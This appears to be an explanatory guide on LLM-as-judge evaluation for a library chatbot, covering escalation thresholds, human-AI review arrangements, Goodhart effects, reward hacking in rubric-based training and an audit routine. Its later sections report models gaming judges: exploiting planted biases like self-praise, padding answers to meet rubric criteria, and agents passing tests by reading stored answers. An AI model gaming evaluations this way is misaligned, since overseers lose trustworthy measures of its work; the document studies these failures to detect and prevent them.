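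Most of the gap comes from Claude Sonnet 4. Experts approved 37% of its scores, compared with 87.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 84.3% of GPT-4o's. Without Claude, the average approval rate for scores is about 86%, the same as the rate for reasons across all three models. Claude was also by far the strictest, giving an average score of 2.18 out of 3, while Gemini averaged 2.96. The researchers had chosen the units for their high quality, so experts might have approved nearly as many scores from a program that gave every unit full marks as they did from Gemini.

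A reason is also easier to approve than a score. An expert can agree that a lesson never asks pupils to explain their results, whether she would score the lesson 1 or 3. Because the experts saw the models' output before responding, we can't tell how many of the approved scores they would have given themselves. The two experts didn't agree closely with each other (their kappa was between 0.29 and 0.49, depending on the subject), so a suggested score could easily have swayed them. Having them score half the units before seeing any model's output would have shown how often they agreed with the models without being influenced by them.

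### Escalating the uncertain cases

Another arrangement accepts the judge's verdict when the judge is confident and passes the rest on. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to set the confidence threshold so that the accepted verdicts agree with people at a chosen rate. The judges in the paper compare pairs of answers, but the method also works for pass-or-fail grades.

The first step is to measure the judge's confidence, c. Models overstate their confidence when asked for it, and the probability a model assigns to its verdict is also too high. Jung and colleagues instead prompt the judge several times, each time with a few example verdicts from a different annotator, and average the resulting probabilities. If the simulated annotators disagree, confidence is low. For GPT-4 on one set of chat answers, this method cut the average gap between confidence and actual agreement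 with human annotators from about 22 points to under 10.

The threshold, λ, then comes from a set of items that people have graded:

1. Choose the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, α, and the acceptable risk of setting the threshold wrongly, δ.
2. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the items above it.
3. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the true rate of disagreement, which allows for bad luck in a small sample.
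4. Lower the threshold step by step, and keep the last value before the limit rises above α.

Suppose the library sets both α and δ at 10%. At a threshold of 0.9, 200 graded replies qualify and the judge is wrong on 12 of them, an error rate of 6% with an upper limit of 8.8%. The upper limit is below 10%, so the library can try a lower threshold. At 0.85, 260 replies qualify and the judge is wrong on 21. The observed rate is 8.1%, but the upper limit is 10.7%, so the library can't lower the threshold that far. The library needs the upper limit because the observed rate can understate the true error rate. When Jung and colleagues used GPT-4's observed rate alone on a collection of summaries, the accepted verdicts met the target in 47.5% of runs, compared with 90.8% for their full method.

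The guarantee is

P(judge agrees with people | c ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that new items resemble the graded ones. In tests, it also held up when the new answers came from different chatbots. But it covers only the average over all accepted verdicts, so a judge that passes everything can still meet the target if nearly all the replies are good. A library worried about bad replies should set a separate threshold for passes and check the error rate among bad replies directly.

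The paper's method saves money by starting with a cheap judge and moving to stronger ones when it isn't confident enough. If none is confident enough, the item gets no verdict. On chat answers, with a target of 85% agreement, the models graded 63.2% of the items. The rest could naturally go to people, but Jung and colleagues didn't test this, and it could be expensive. At that rate, the librarians would have to grade about 14,700 of the month's 40,000 replies. Those replies would also be harder to grade, since people agreed with one another less on the items that got no verdict (82% sided with the majority, compared with 90% on the graded items).

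### Errors the judge is sure about

Giving the uncertain items to people raises overall accuracy by

s(h − j)

where s is the share of items they receive, and h and j are the accuracy of people and of the judge on those items. The judge may be better than people overall, as long as people are better where it is unsure.

This condition held in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google DeepMind. An AI fact-checker and a pool of online raters each assessed 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's replies. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of them and the raters' majority verdict on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, however, it was right on only 60.5% and the raters on 71.3%. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences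 on which they measured the gain, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

Two follow-up studies found much less benefit. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), escalation raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, because GPT-5-mini was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used 3,957 questions relevant to safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous. Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3% and the majority of three raters on 62.5%. Choosing whichever was right each time would have scored 78.0%, because the raters were right on many questions that Claude got wrong. But across 260 set-ups, even the best selection rule for each scored an average of 0.3 points below always using the more accurate source.

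Under escalation, people never see the judge's confident errors. Suppose the chatbot tells borrowers that the card desk closes at five, as many library desks do, but it actually closes at noon. The judge may pass this reply with high confidence because it was trained on similar text. If the judge is unsure, a stronger model may make the same mistake and pass the reply. Setting the threshold doesn't prevent this, because such errors can fall within the permitted 10%. To find confident errors, the library also has to send librarians some replies from above the threshold.

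### Giving people help instead of a verdict

When the library sends a librarian a hard case, it could include something the judge has found. McAleese and colleagues introduced an early example of this approach in 2024 with CriticGPT, which writes critiques of programs to help people find bugs. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

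Jain and colleagues tested which parts of a model's work help people. Their fact-checker splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. Each of ten conditions had a separate group of about 72 raters. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of this output. The table covers the 280 low-confidence sentences. Raters without help were right on 71.3% of the sentences that the fact-checker got right, and on 61.5% of those it got wrong.

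| What raters saw | When the fact-checker was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | better (79.3%) | no clear change (64.0%) |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | no clear change | no clear change |
| The overall verdict alone | better | no clear change |
| The verdict and the model's confidence | better | worse |
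| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | better (84% to 86%) | worse |

In the last two rows, raters trusted the fact-checker too much, even when it was wrong. Warnings that the verdict could be incorrect didn't prevent this. Showing the fact-checker's full output helped most when it was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so overall accuracy barely changed. Only the quotations with search results significantly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. They gave raters material to check without a conclusion, and could be useful even when the fact-checker drew the wrong conclusion from them. The opposing cases may have failed partly because raters had to read twice as much as in any other condition.

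When more raters used the quotations on each low-confidence sentence, their majority verdicts brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, two points above escalation to raters without help. But these raters had also had more practice, which may account for about half of the gain, since practised raters with no help reached 90.3% in a later round under the same escalation rule. In that round, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the full output with verdicts and confidence made raters significantly worse. A team that adopts a form of help should therefore keep comparing it with no help as its raters improve.

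A model can still influence raters who aren't told which answer it ranks first. Shi and colleagues showed raters up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short argument and no confidence score. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, the raters' majority answer was right 20.6% of the time with this help and 36.7% without it. Accuracy on the other questions was higher with the help, so overall accuracy hardly differed. On a test of detecting lies, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but one of its alternatives was right, raters who picked from the list found the right answer only 11% of the time. The researchers caution that these comparisons don't prove the help caused the difference, but a library that looked only at overall accuracy would miss that raters corrected fewer of the model's mistakes.

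Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with two suggested answers. On the questions where the model was least confident, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions, and where the model was wrong, the improvement was too small to be conclusive. For the library, it would be safer to show the librarian the relevant paragraph of the rules without the judge's opinion of the reply.

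### People choose the facts and the judge finds them

In the arrangements so far, people respond to the judge's work or take the cases it couldn't settle. Dietz instead recommends having people first decide which facts a good answer needs, so that the judge only has to look for those facts in each answer. Search researchers have used this method, known as nugget-based judging, for over two decades, and language models now do the matching that people once did by hand.

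For a question about a lost card, a librarian might list four facts:

- Borrowers get a new card at the front desk.
- They need to bring identification.
- The replacement is free.
- The desk closes at noon.

The judge searches each reply for these facts and quotes the passage where it finds one. A reply that contains three of the four facts scores 75%. The librarian never has to turn a long reply into a single number, which Dietz thinks people do badly, and she writes the list without a machine score to anchor her. If she later changes a fact, the judge can regrade every reply to the question. If 300 common questions account for half of the month's traffic, 300 lists would cover 20,000 replies.

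The physicians who wrote criteria for each medical question in HealthBench did something similar. The method suits questions with definite answers but helps little with judging tone or fairness. If a reply included all four facts but also invented an appointment system, the judge would ignore the invention unless the list also named likely errors. The judge can also match a passage to a fact incorrectly, for instance by giving a reply credit for the identification requirement when it says borrowers don't need any. Librarians can find such mistakes by checking some of the quoted passages against the facts.

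People often notice that a fact is missing only when they read answers, which is a form of criteria drift. Tools can help by suggesting facts or grouping similar answers, but a model's suggestions bring anchoring back when the librarian is deciding what matters. Dietz argues that the tools under development let people take the initiative, but gives no results.

### Teachers and AI judges on one panel

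People and judges can also vote on equal terms, as they have since 2025 at No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments for schools. The company's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* explains its method, comparative judgement. A teacher reads two pieces of writing and picks the better one, without a rubric. An algorithm then turns many such choices by many teachers into a scale. It usually uses the equation given earlier for position bias, without the bias term, to find the positions of the pieces on the scale that best explain all the choices.

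No More Marking recommends that AI judges make 90% of the comparisons and teachers 10%, and says a person then sees every piece of writing twice. This requires each piece to appear in about 20 comparisons. For a class of 30, that makes 300 comparisons, 30 of them by teachers. At the 27 to 34 seconds per decision that the company reports, the teachers would need about 15 minutes in total. Elsewhere, the company promises six minutes for 30 essays, which is too short for a person to see each one twice at that speed.

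No More Marking also reports that its AI judges agree with human decisions 82% to 83% of the time. In *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, the company says that all the really big disagreements in nearly 200,000 pieces of writing were human errors, though the AI was probably wrong in a few smaller ones. The company is reporting on its own product, and it decided which side was wrong. An outside check could have new teachers judge the disputed pairs without knowing which choice the AI judges had made.

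Much of the appeal of comparative judgement comes from using many judges. *Comparative Judgement*, from the English exam board AQA, explains that combining many examiners' decisions prevents one rogue judgement from deciding a pupil's result. It cites a review in which a reliability measure for such assessments ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 is total agreement. AI judges that share a model also share its tendencies, so they could raise this figure without making the results more accurate.

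The teachers' votes can do little to correct such a habit. Suppose a plainly written essay wins both of its comparisons by teachers but only 6 of its 18 by AI judges. Its 8 wins out of 20 put it below the middle of the scale if its opponents were typical. The teachers' votes would be more useful as a check on the AI judges than as a tenth of the total. If teachers often prefer plain essays that the AI judges reject, the school has evidence of bias and can correct for it or have teachers compare those essays again.

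*Principles of AI use in marking*, from England's qualifications regulator, Ofqual, states that using AI as the sole means of deciding a student's mark breaks Ofqual's rules. A panel in which people cast 10% of the votes doesn't rely solely on AI, but a teacher who disagrees with the panel may still be unable to change the mark.

The table compares the arrangements as the library might use them.

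| Arrangement | Who sees what, and in which order | Who can overturn whom |
|---|---|---|
| Review after the judge | The judge grades first. The librarian sees its grade before giving hers. | The librarian can overturn the judge, but its grade influences hers. |
| Judge as second opinion | The librarian grades first. The judge grades without seeing her grade, and a colleague sees both if they differ. | The colleague can overturn either. |
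| Escalation | The judge grades everything. The librarian sees only the replies on which it is unsure. | The librarian decides those replies. Nobody overturns the judge's confident verdicts. |
| Assistance with evidence | The judge finds relevant passages. The librarian reads them with the reply, without seeing a verdict. | The librarian decides. |
| Key facts | The librarian lists the facts before seeing any scores. The judge then looks for them in every reply. | The librarian can change the list or reject a match, and the scores change with it. |
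| Mixed panel | Librarians and AI judges compare pairs of replies without seeing one another's choices. | Neither can overturn the other directly. The side with more votes has more influence. |

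## Choosing and training systems on the judge's scores, and rechecking the judge

In the examples so far, the judge graded replies the chatbot had already written, so the scores had no effect on the replies. The scores do affect the replies if the library sends the highest-scoring of 16 replies the chatbot writes to each question, keeps whichever prompt gets the best pass rate, or trains the chatbot to earn high scores. All three methods favour replies that the judge overrates as well as replies that are good. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it.

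### Why agreement falls after selection

Suppose a judge's score s is the reply's true quality q plus an error e. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.75. Both average zero, follow a bell curve and are unrelated to each other. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1.25, and their correlation with quality is

1 / √(1² + 0.75²) = 0.8

which is good for a judge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of a high score is real:

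E(q | s) = s × 1² / (1² + 0.75²) = 0.64s

The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the reply with the highest judge score out of 16 therefore raises the average score by 1.77 × 1.25, or 2.2 points. Average quality rises by only 0.64 × 2.2, or 1.4 points. The other 0.8 points are error, because the judge has usually overrated the reply it scores highest.

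Selection was still worthwhile here, since a perfect judge would have gained only 1.77. But the score overstates the improvement by more than half, and the judge agrees less with people on the chosen replies. The judge hasn't changed, but selection has removed most of the low scores and left replies that are harder to tell apart, so the correlation between score and quality among them is only about 0.59.

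A correction measured before the selection would not fix this problem. The judge's average error on ordinary replies is zero, so the library would subtract nothing and report a gain of 2.2. To get the right figure, the librarians have to grade a random sample of the chosen replies.

### Rare, large errors

If the judge's errors follow a bell curve, selecting replies more strictly by score always improves quality, though by less than the scores rise. The highest-scoring of 1,000 replies would gain 4.1 in score and 2.6 in quality. If the errors are heavier-tailed, meaning that very large ones are much more common than in a bell curve, stricter selection can make the replies worse.

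Suppose the same judge also has a flaw that adds ten points to one reply in 50, regardless of quality. A test on 100 replies would include about two of these, which the librarians might dismiss as oddities. But when the judge is used to choose the best of several replies, a reply with the extra points almost always gets the highest score if one is present. The chance of at least one being present is 28% among 16 replies and 87% among 100.

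| | Best of 16 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's score, without the flaw | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Winner's quality, without the flaw | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Winner's score, with the flaw | 4.4 | 9.7 |
| Winner's quality, with the flaw | 1.0 | 0.6 |

With the flaw, choosing from more replies more than doubles the winning score and lowers the quality.

Developers often limit how far training may move a model from its original version, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, to try to contain the damage from an imperfect reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when the reward's errors are light-tailed, loosening this limit lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high quality. When the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high rewards but are no better than the original model. The reward models Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to have light-tailed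 errors, but they warn that future rewards may not, since heavy-tailed distributions are common in practice.

### Reranking search results with the judge

In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a system and its evaluation use the same judge. The judge was Umbrela, an LLM that labels documents by how relevant they are to a query. They used Umbrela's labels to reorder each system's results for the 60 best search systems submitted to a 2024 competition, then scored the original and reordered results with both human labels and Umbrela's. The score, NDCG, gives most credit for relevant documents near the top of the list, and a perfect order scores 1.

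Reordering improved the systems under human grading, so a good judge can be a useful part of a system. But Umbrela then became a much worse evaluator of those systems:

| | Original results | Reordered by Umbrela |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau between Umbrela's ranking and people's | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Pairs of systems in the wrong order | 8% | 18% |

Among the top 20 reordered systems, tau fell to 0.44, which means that Umbrela put about 28% of the pairs in the wrong order. Umbrela also gave twelve systems near-perfect scores, above 0.95, while their scores from human labels were between 0.68 and 0.72.

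This is circularity, the mistake of evaluating a system with the same signal used to build or select it. If you made an answer key from a search engine's own top ten results, that engine would get full marks for any query. The experiment is an extreme case, because the systems were reordered using the same labels that were later used to score them. The twelve systems were also within 0.04 of each other on human labels, so even an independent judge might have misordered some of them. But these small differences can't explain why Umbrela's scores were more than 0.2 too high.

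A team can therefore use the judge to improve a system if it measures the improvement some other way. This is difficult because the team may not know what a supplier has put into a system. One of the original 60 systems already contained an LLM evaluator, and that system scored 0.81 when Umbrela judged it and 0.63 when people did.

*Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, a post on evaluating AI systems, warns that circularity produces high, confident scores that give no sign of a problem, and that no better rubric or prompt can fix this. The reranking experiment supports the warning about high scores, but it didn't test other prompts.

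### When an optimiser rewrites the prompt

Choosing prompts by score can go wrong even when no model is trained. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system meant to improve a judge that rated the software quality of collections of code from 1 to 5. A second model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions, and a program kept the version that brought the judge's ratings closest to a set of reference ratings.

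One rewrite of the judge's prompt replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. With no criteria to apply, the judge returned prose instead of ratings, and the program recorded a 3 wherever it couldn't find a number. Since a constant 3 was closer to the average reference rating than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program adopted the new prompt. In another case, agents passed every test by reading stored answers, although their true pass rate was 68%.

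Wahi's report is one engineer's account of ten small test suites, so it can't show how common such failures are. People rated only 15 of the 54 code collections, and a model tuned to their ratings rated the rest. But the example shows that closer agreement with reference grades isn't always an improvement, because the winning judge had stopped grading.

### Judges as training signals

Researchers have trained models on other models' verdicts for several years. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trace the use of written criteria as rewards to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. That method uses a fixed list of principles to guide training on every kind of question.

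In the same year, Gao and colleagues measured how such training goes wrong. They worked with reward models, which learn from comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer. Human comparisons are expensive, so they had one large reward model play the part of people and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept climbing. Two curves fitted the gold score well:

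Best of n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how quickly the damage builds up. When the best of 16 answers is selected, d is about 1.35. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), after which further selection lowers the gold score. Gao and colleagues worked out the curve from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

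The bell-curve example can't produce such a fall, because quality always rises with the score there. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any that the reward model was trained on. For instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were little better than chance. Penalising divergence only had the same effect as stopping training earlier. In their model, training in k rounds, each with a new reward model trained on fresh comparisons, raises the final gold score by βd log k, but they didn't test this experimentally.

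Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a given number of comparisons can take a model. They prove an upper limit on the average gain in quality:

Gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the permitted divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of quality among possible answers, and p the share of graded answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise the limit, but more comparisons still raise it slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million increases it by only about 38%, even if every graded answer is relevant to every prompt. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted square-root-of-a-logarithm growth explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Both studies used a model in place of human graders, so neither shows when people would notice the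 decline.

### Rubrics as rewards

By 2026, developers commonly used an LLM judge and a rubric to train models on open-ended questions. Training on the library's questions would work like this:

1. The chatbot writes a group of replies to one question, say 16.
2. The judge marks each criterion in that question's rubric as met or unmet.
3. A program adds the weights of the criteria met and divides by the total weight, which gives the reward R.
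4. The program subtracts the group's average reward from R and divides by the group's standard deviation.
5. Training makes replies with positive results more probable and those with negative results less probable.

A borrower would never see most of these replies, but every mistake by the judge affects what the chatbot learns. If the judge gives a reply credit for explaining the identification rule when the reply only mentions the word "identification", the chatbot learns to mention the word.

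Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions in this way. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models regraded the answers. The researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met but all three panel members rejected.

With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The weak judge made three kinds of mistake about equally often. It accepted part of a requirement as the whole, treated something unstated as stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact point. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

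### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

Even with a better judge, a model can learn to meet the rubric's criteria while writing worse answers. The three panel models compared a model's answers from before and after medical training with the strong judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales of 1 to 7, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

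About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Under 9% depended on correctness or on leaving something out. It's much easier to list the facts an answer needs than all the ways it could be wrong or bloated. The answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that the link between the weights and this change is a correlation, and they didn't test whether different weights would prevent it.

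No person graded the two models' answers, so the models' preference for the original without the rubric isn't conclusive. But it is more convincing than a preference for the longer answers would be, because judges usually favour length. The library could add penalties for likely inventions, such as a false fee, to its own rubric. It could also periodically have librarians choose between whole replies without using the rubric. Their reasons could supply new criteria, which would be another case of criteria drift.

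### Biases that are hard to see before training

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge to tell when a model began to exploit them. The reward was an ordinary judge's score plus 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The features were certain words, a blessing, self-praise and a particular format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench's medical questions.

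The model exploited the bias in six of the eight set-ups, starting between step 68 and step 478. It started sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers. Agreement tests are also most likely to miss these biases, because a judge that rewards a feature of good answers mostly agrees with people before the model is trained on its scores.

The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after ordinary training, and 36.1 after training with the bias towards self-praise.

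Studies cited by Dietz and colleagues found that judges can also be made to give high scores to worthless answers. An exceptionally high score therefore doesn't guarantee an exceptionally good reply, and a team should include some of its top-scoring replies in every human check.

### What helped, and how researchers noticed

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. At each training step, they removed a random share of each question's criteria before calculating the reward, always keeping at least three, so a model couldn't rely on any one criterion to earn a reward at every step. They scored all replies to a question on the same shortened rubric to keep the scores comparable. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much, graded answers to separate test questions every 20 steps.

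On medical questions with the full rubric, the score Sonnet gave peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising to 72%. The table shows Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model with the full rubric and with about half the criteria removed at each step.

| Training | Best score | Average over steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
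| Medical, half removed | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, half removed | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Removing criteria reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. On science, the late scores were still about 12 points below the best one. Stopping at the right time would have helped more than removing criteria, since even the full rubric gave 67.5% at its peak. But the researchers couldn't have used the training judge's score to decide when to stop, because it kept rising.

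Yang and colleagues could tell only because a second judge also scored the answers. Excessive strictness would lower the second judge's scores throughout, but it couldn't by itself make them fall while the first judge's rose. The second judge's errors might still change as the model changes, so they also examined the answers and found that these had become more alike and more like templates.

A second judge can also share the first one's weakness. Wang and colleagues tested their instruction-following models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that an LLM judge scores. The model trained to praise itself scored 10.5, while the model trained without that bias scored 8.5. On a test of whether the models had followed instructions, the self-praising model scored 23.7 and the other scored 33.3. A team that checked its training only with Arena-Hard would have chosen the model that was worse at following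 instructions.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't need another judge. They had the model being trained answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured the probability it assigned to the same answers without the rubric. The difference between the probabilities with and without the rubric shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric's criteria. Changes in this difference closely followed the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and with the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking or began to grow midway through training. This is an inexpensive way to decide when to call in better graders, but the researchers confirmed it only against other models.

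*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing the rubric before training, which could be combined with these measures. A rubric's performance on a fixed set of answers is less informative, because training produces new answers. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) predicted people's preferences more accurately on three benchmarks with shorter rubrics written by comparing good and bad answers, but such benchmarks measure agreement only on existing answers.

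### Preference leakage

Even a judge that never supplied a reward may have influenced a system through the system's training data. Suppose a supplier trains the library's new chatbot on 10,000 replies written by model A, and the library then grades the chatbot with model A or a closely related model. The chatbot has picked up some of A's habits, and the judge may give those habits higher scores. Dawei Li and colleagues called this preference leakage in a 2025 paper that Dietz and colleagues cite. It resembles self-preference, but the chatbot and the judge can have different names and come from different companies.

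The library could measure the effect with two chatbots that are identical except that the first was trained on replies written by model A and the second on replies written by model B. Suppose judge A favours the first chatbot by 6 points, judge B favours the second by 4, and the librarians favour the first by 1. Relative to the librarians, each judge favours the chatbot trained on its own model's writing by 5 points. The average of the two judges' results would match the librarians' result here, but only because the judges' biases happen to be equal and opposite.

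Few libraries could train two chatbots for a test, but any library can ask its supplier which models wrote or filtered the training data. Dietz and colleagues recommend reserving one model family for evaluation, or using several judges and excluding the vote of any judge that shares a lineage with the system. Valence, an AI coaching company in one of their case studies, uses different models to write and to score, and checks the scores against human grades, which are the best safeguard when the lineage is unknown.

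### A routine for rechecking

A single test can't justify using a judge indefinitely, because the chatbot, the judge and the questions all change. The library can recheck its judge as follows:

1. **Keep one judge out of development.** Nobody uses it to write training data, reward replies, or choose prompts and versions. If the library does use its scores to decide when to stop training, it has become part of the selection, and people must measure the final version.
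2. **Grade each new chatbot by hand.** The librarians grade a random audit sample of its replies without seeing the judge's scores. A judge that ranked last year's chatbots correctly may not recognise what is better about this year's.
3. **Retest after any change to the judge's model, prompt or rubric.** Suppliers can update a model without notice, so the library should also rerun the judge every week on a fixed set of a few hundred replies. Changed verdicts on the same replies show that the judge has changed, at no cost in human grading. If the rubric changes, the librarians have to regrade the set too.
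4. **Use ordinary code for checks that don't need judgement.** A program can reject a missing grade or an empty rubric, and no judge's score should overrule it. Wahi recommends this, along with a set of held-out cases that the optimiser never sees. If the pass rate rises on the other cases and not on these, the optimiser is probably fitting to its tests.
5. **Plant a few impossible cases.** Wahi also suggests including tests that no honest system can pass, so that a perfect score is a sign of cheating.
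6. **Check what happened to the borrowers.** The library can count how many got a new card without asking again. It can also run an A/B test, sending some borrowers to the old chatbot and others to the new one at random. If the judge prefers the new chatbot but its borrowers have to come back more often, the higher score isn't worth much.

The last step can allow a team to use less human grading earlier on. Canva, a design software company, tested its search engine with artificial documents and searches created by a language model. No person checked the first results, partly because the company wanted to keep customers' documents private. Each search had one known right answer, the search engine contained no language model, and changes that passed were still tested with real users. According to Dietz and colleagues, this arrangement works if the early results point in the same direction as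 the later ones.

### How many replies to audit

Suppose the judge agreed with the librarians on 84% of replies in its original test, and the library wants to know if agreement has fallen to 74%. At the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting the fall, it needs

n = [1.96√(0.84 × 0.16) + 0.84√(0.74 × 0.26)]² / (0.84 − 0.74)² ≈ 118

The 0.84 before the second square root is a constant for 80% power, and it equals the original agreement rate only by coincidence. With 118 replies, the alarm goes off if the judge and the librarians agree on 91 or fewer. The librarians already grade 200 a month, so this audit adds no work. Detecting a fall of only five points would take about 450 replies.

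The calculation treats the 84% as exact. If it came from a test on 100 replies, the true figure could easily be several points higher or lower. With that uncertainty included, an audit of 118 replies would detect the fall less than half the time. The library would need about 260 replies in the original test and another 260 in the audit. It could instead set 84% as the standard the judge must meet, in which case 118 replies would be enough.

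The judge can also become more lenient without a noticeable drop in overall agreement. In the original test, it passed 43% of bad replies. To detect a rise to 60%, the librarians need to grade about 66 bad replies, or about 220 random replies if 30% are bad. If bad replies are rare, they can grade extra ones from complaints, but they must exclude these when estimating the average.

Testing every month also produces false alarms. A judge that hasn't changed has about a 2.5% chance of showing a significant fall in any one month, and a 26% chance of doing so at least once in a year. After a first alarm, the library should grade a second random sample before it replaces the judge. In the meantime, it can stop using the scores for decisions that would be hard to reverse.

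### When to stop using the judge

The library has the clearest reason to stop training when the judge's scores rise from one version of the chatbot to the next while the librarians' grades for the same versions fall by more than chance would explain. The chatbot is then learning to raise its scores in ways that hurt borrowers, and more training will probably make the problem worse. The library should stop, go back to the last version the librarians graded well, and find out which replies the judge overrated.

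The library should also stop using the judge if a second audit confirms that agreement has fallen below the standard, if the judge misses a larger number of serious failures than the library decided in advance to accept, or if it reverses the librarians' ranking of the candidate chatbots. If the library discovers that the judge helped to train or select one chatbot, it should discard the judge's scores for that chatbot, though the judge may still be fit to grade unrelated ones.

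After stopping, the library may still be able to combine the judge's scores with fresh human grades to estimate a monthly pass rate, because that estimate doesn't depend on the judge being accurate. It shouldn't use the scores to reward replies, choose between chatbots or approve replies unread until the judge has passed a new test. The librarians should also recheck every choice the library has made from the scores since the last successful audit, starting with the version of the chatbot that borrowers are using now.
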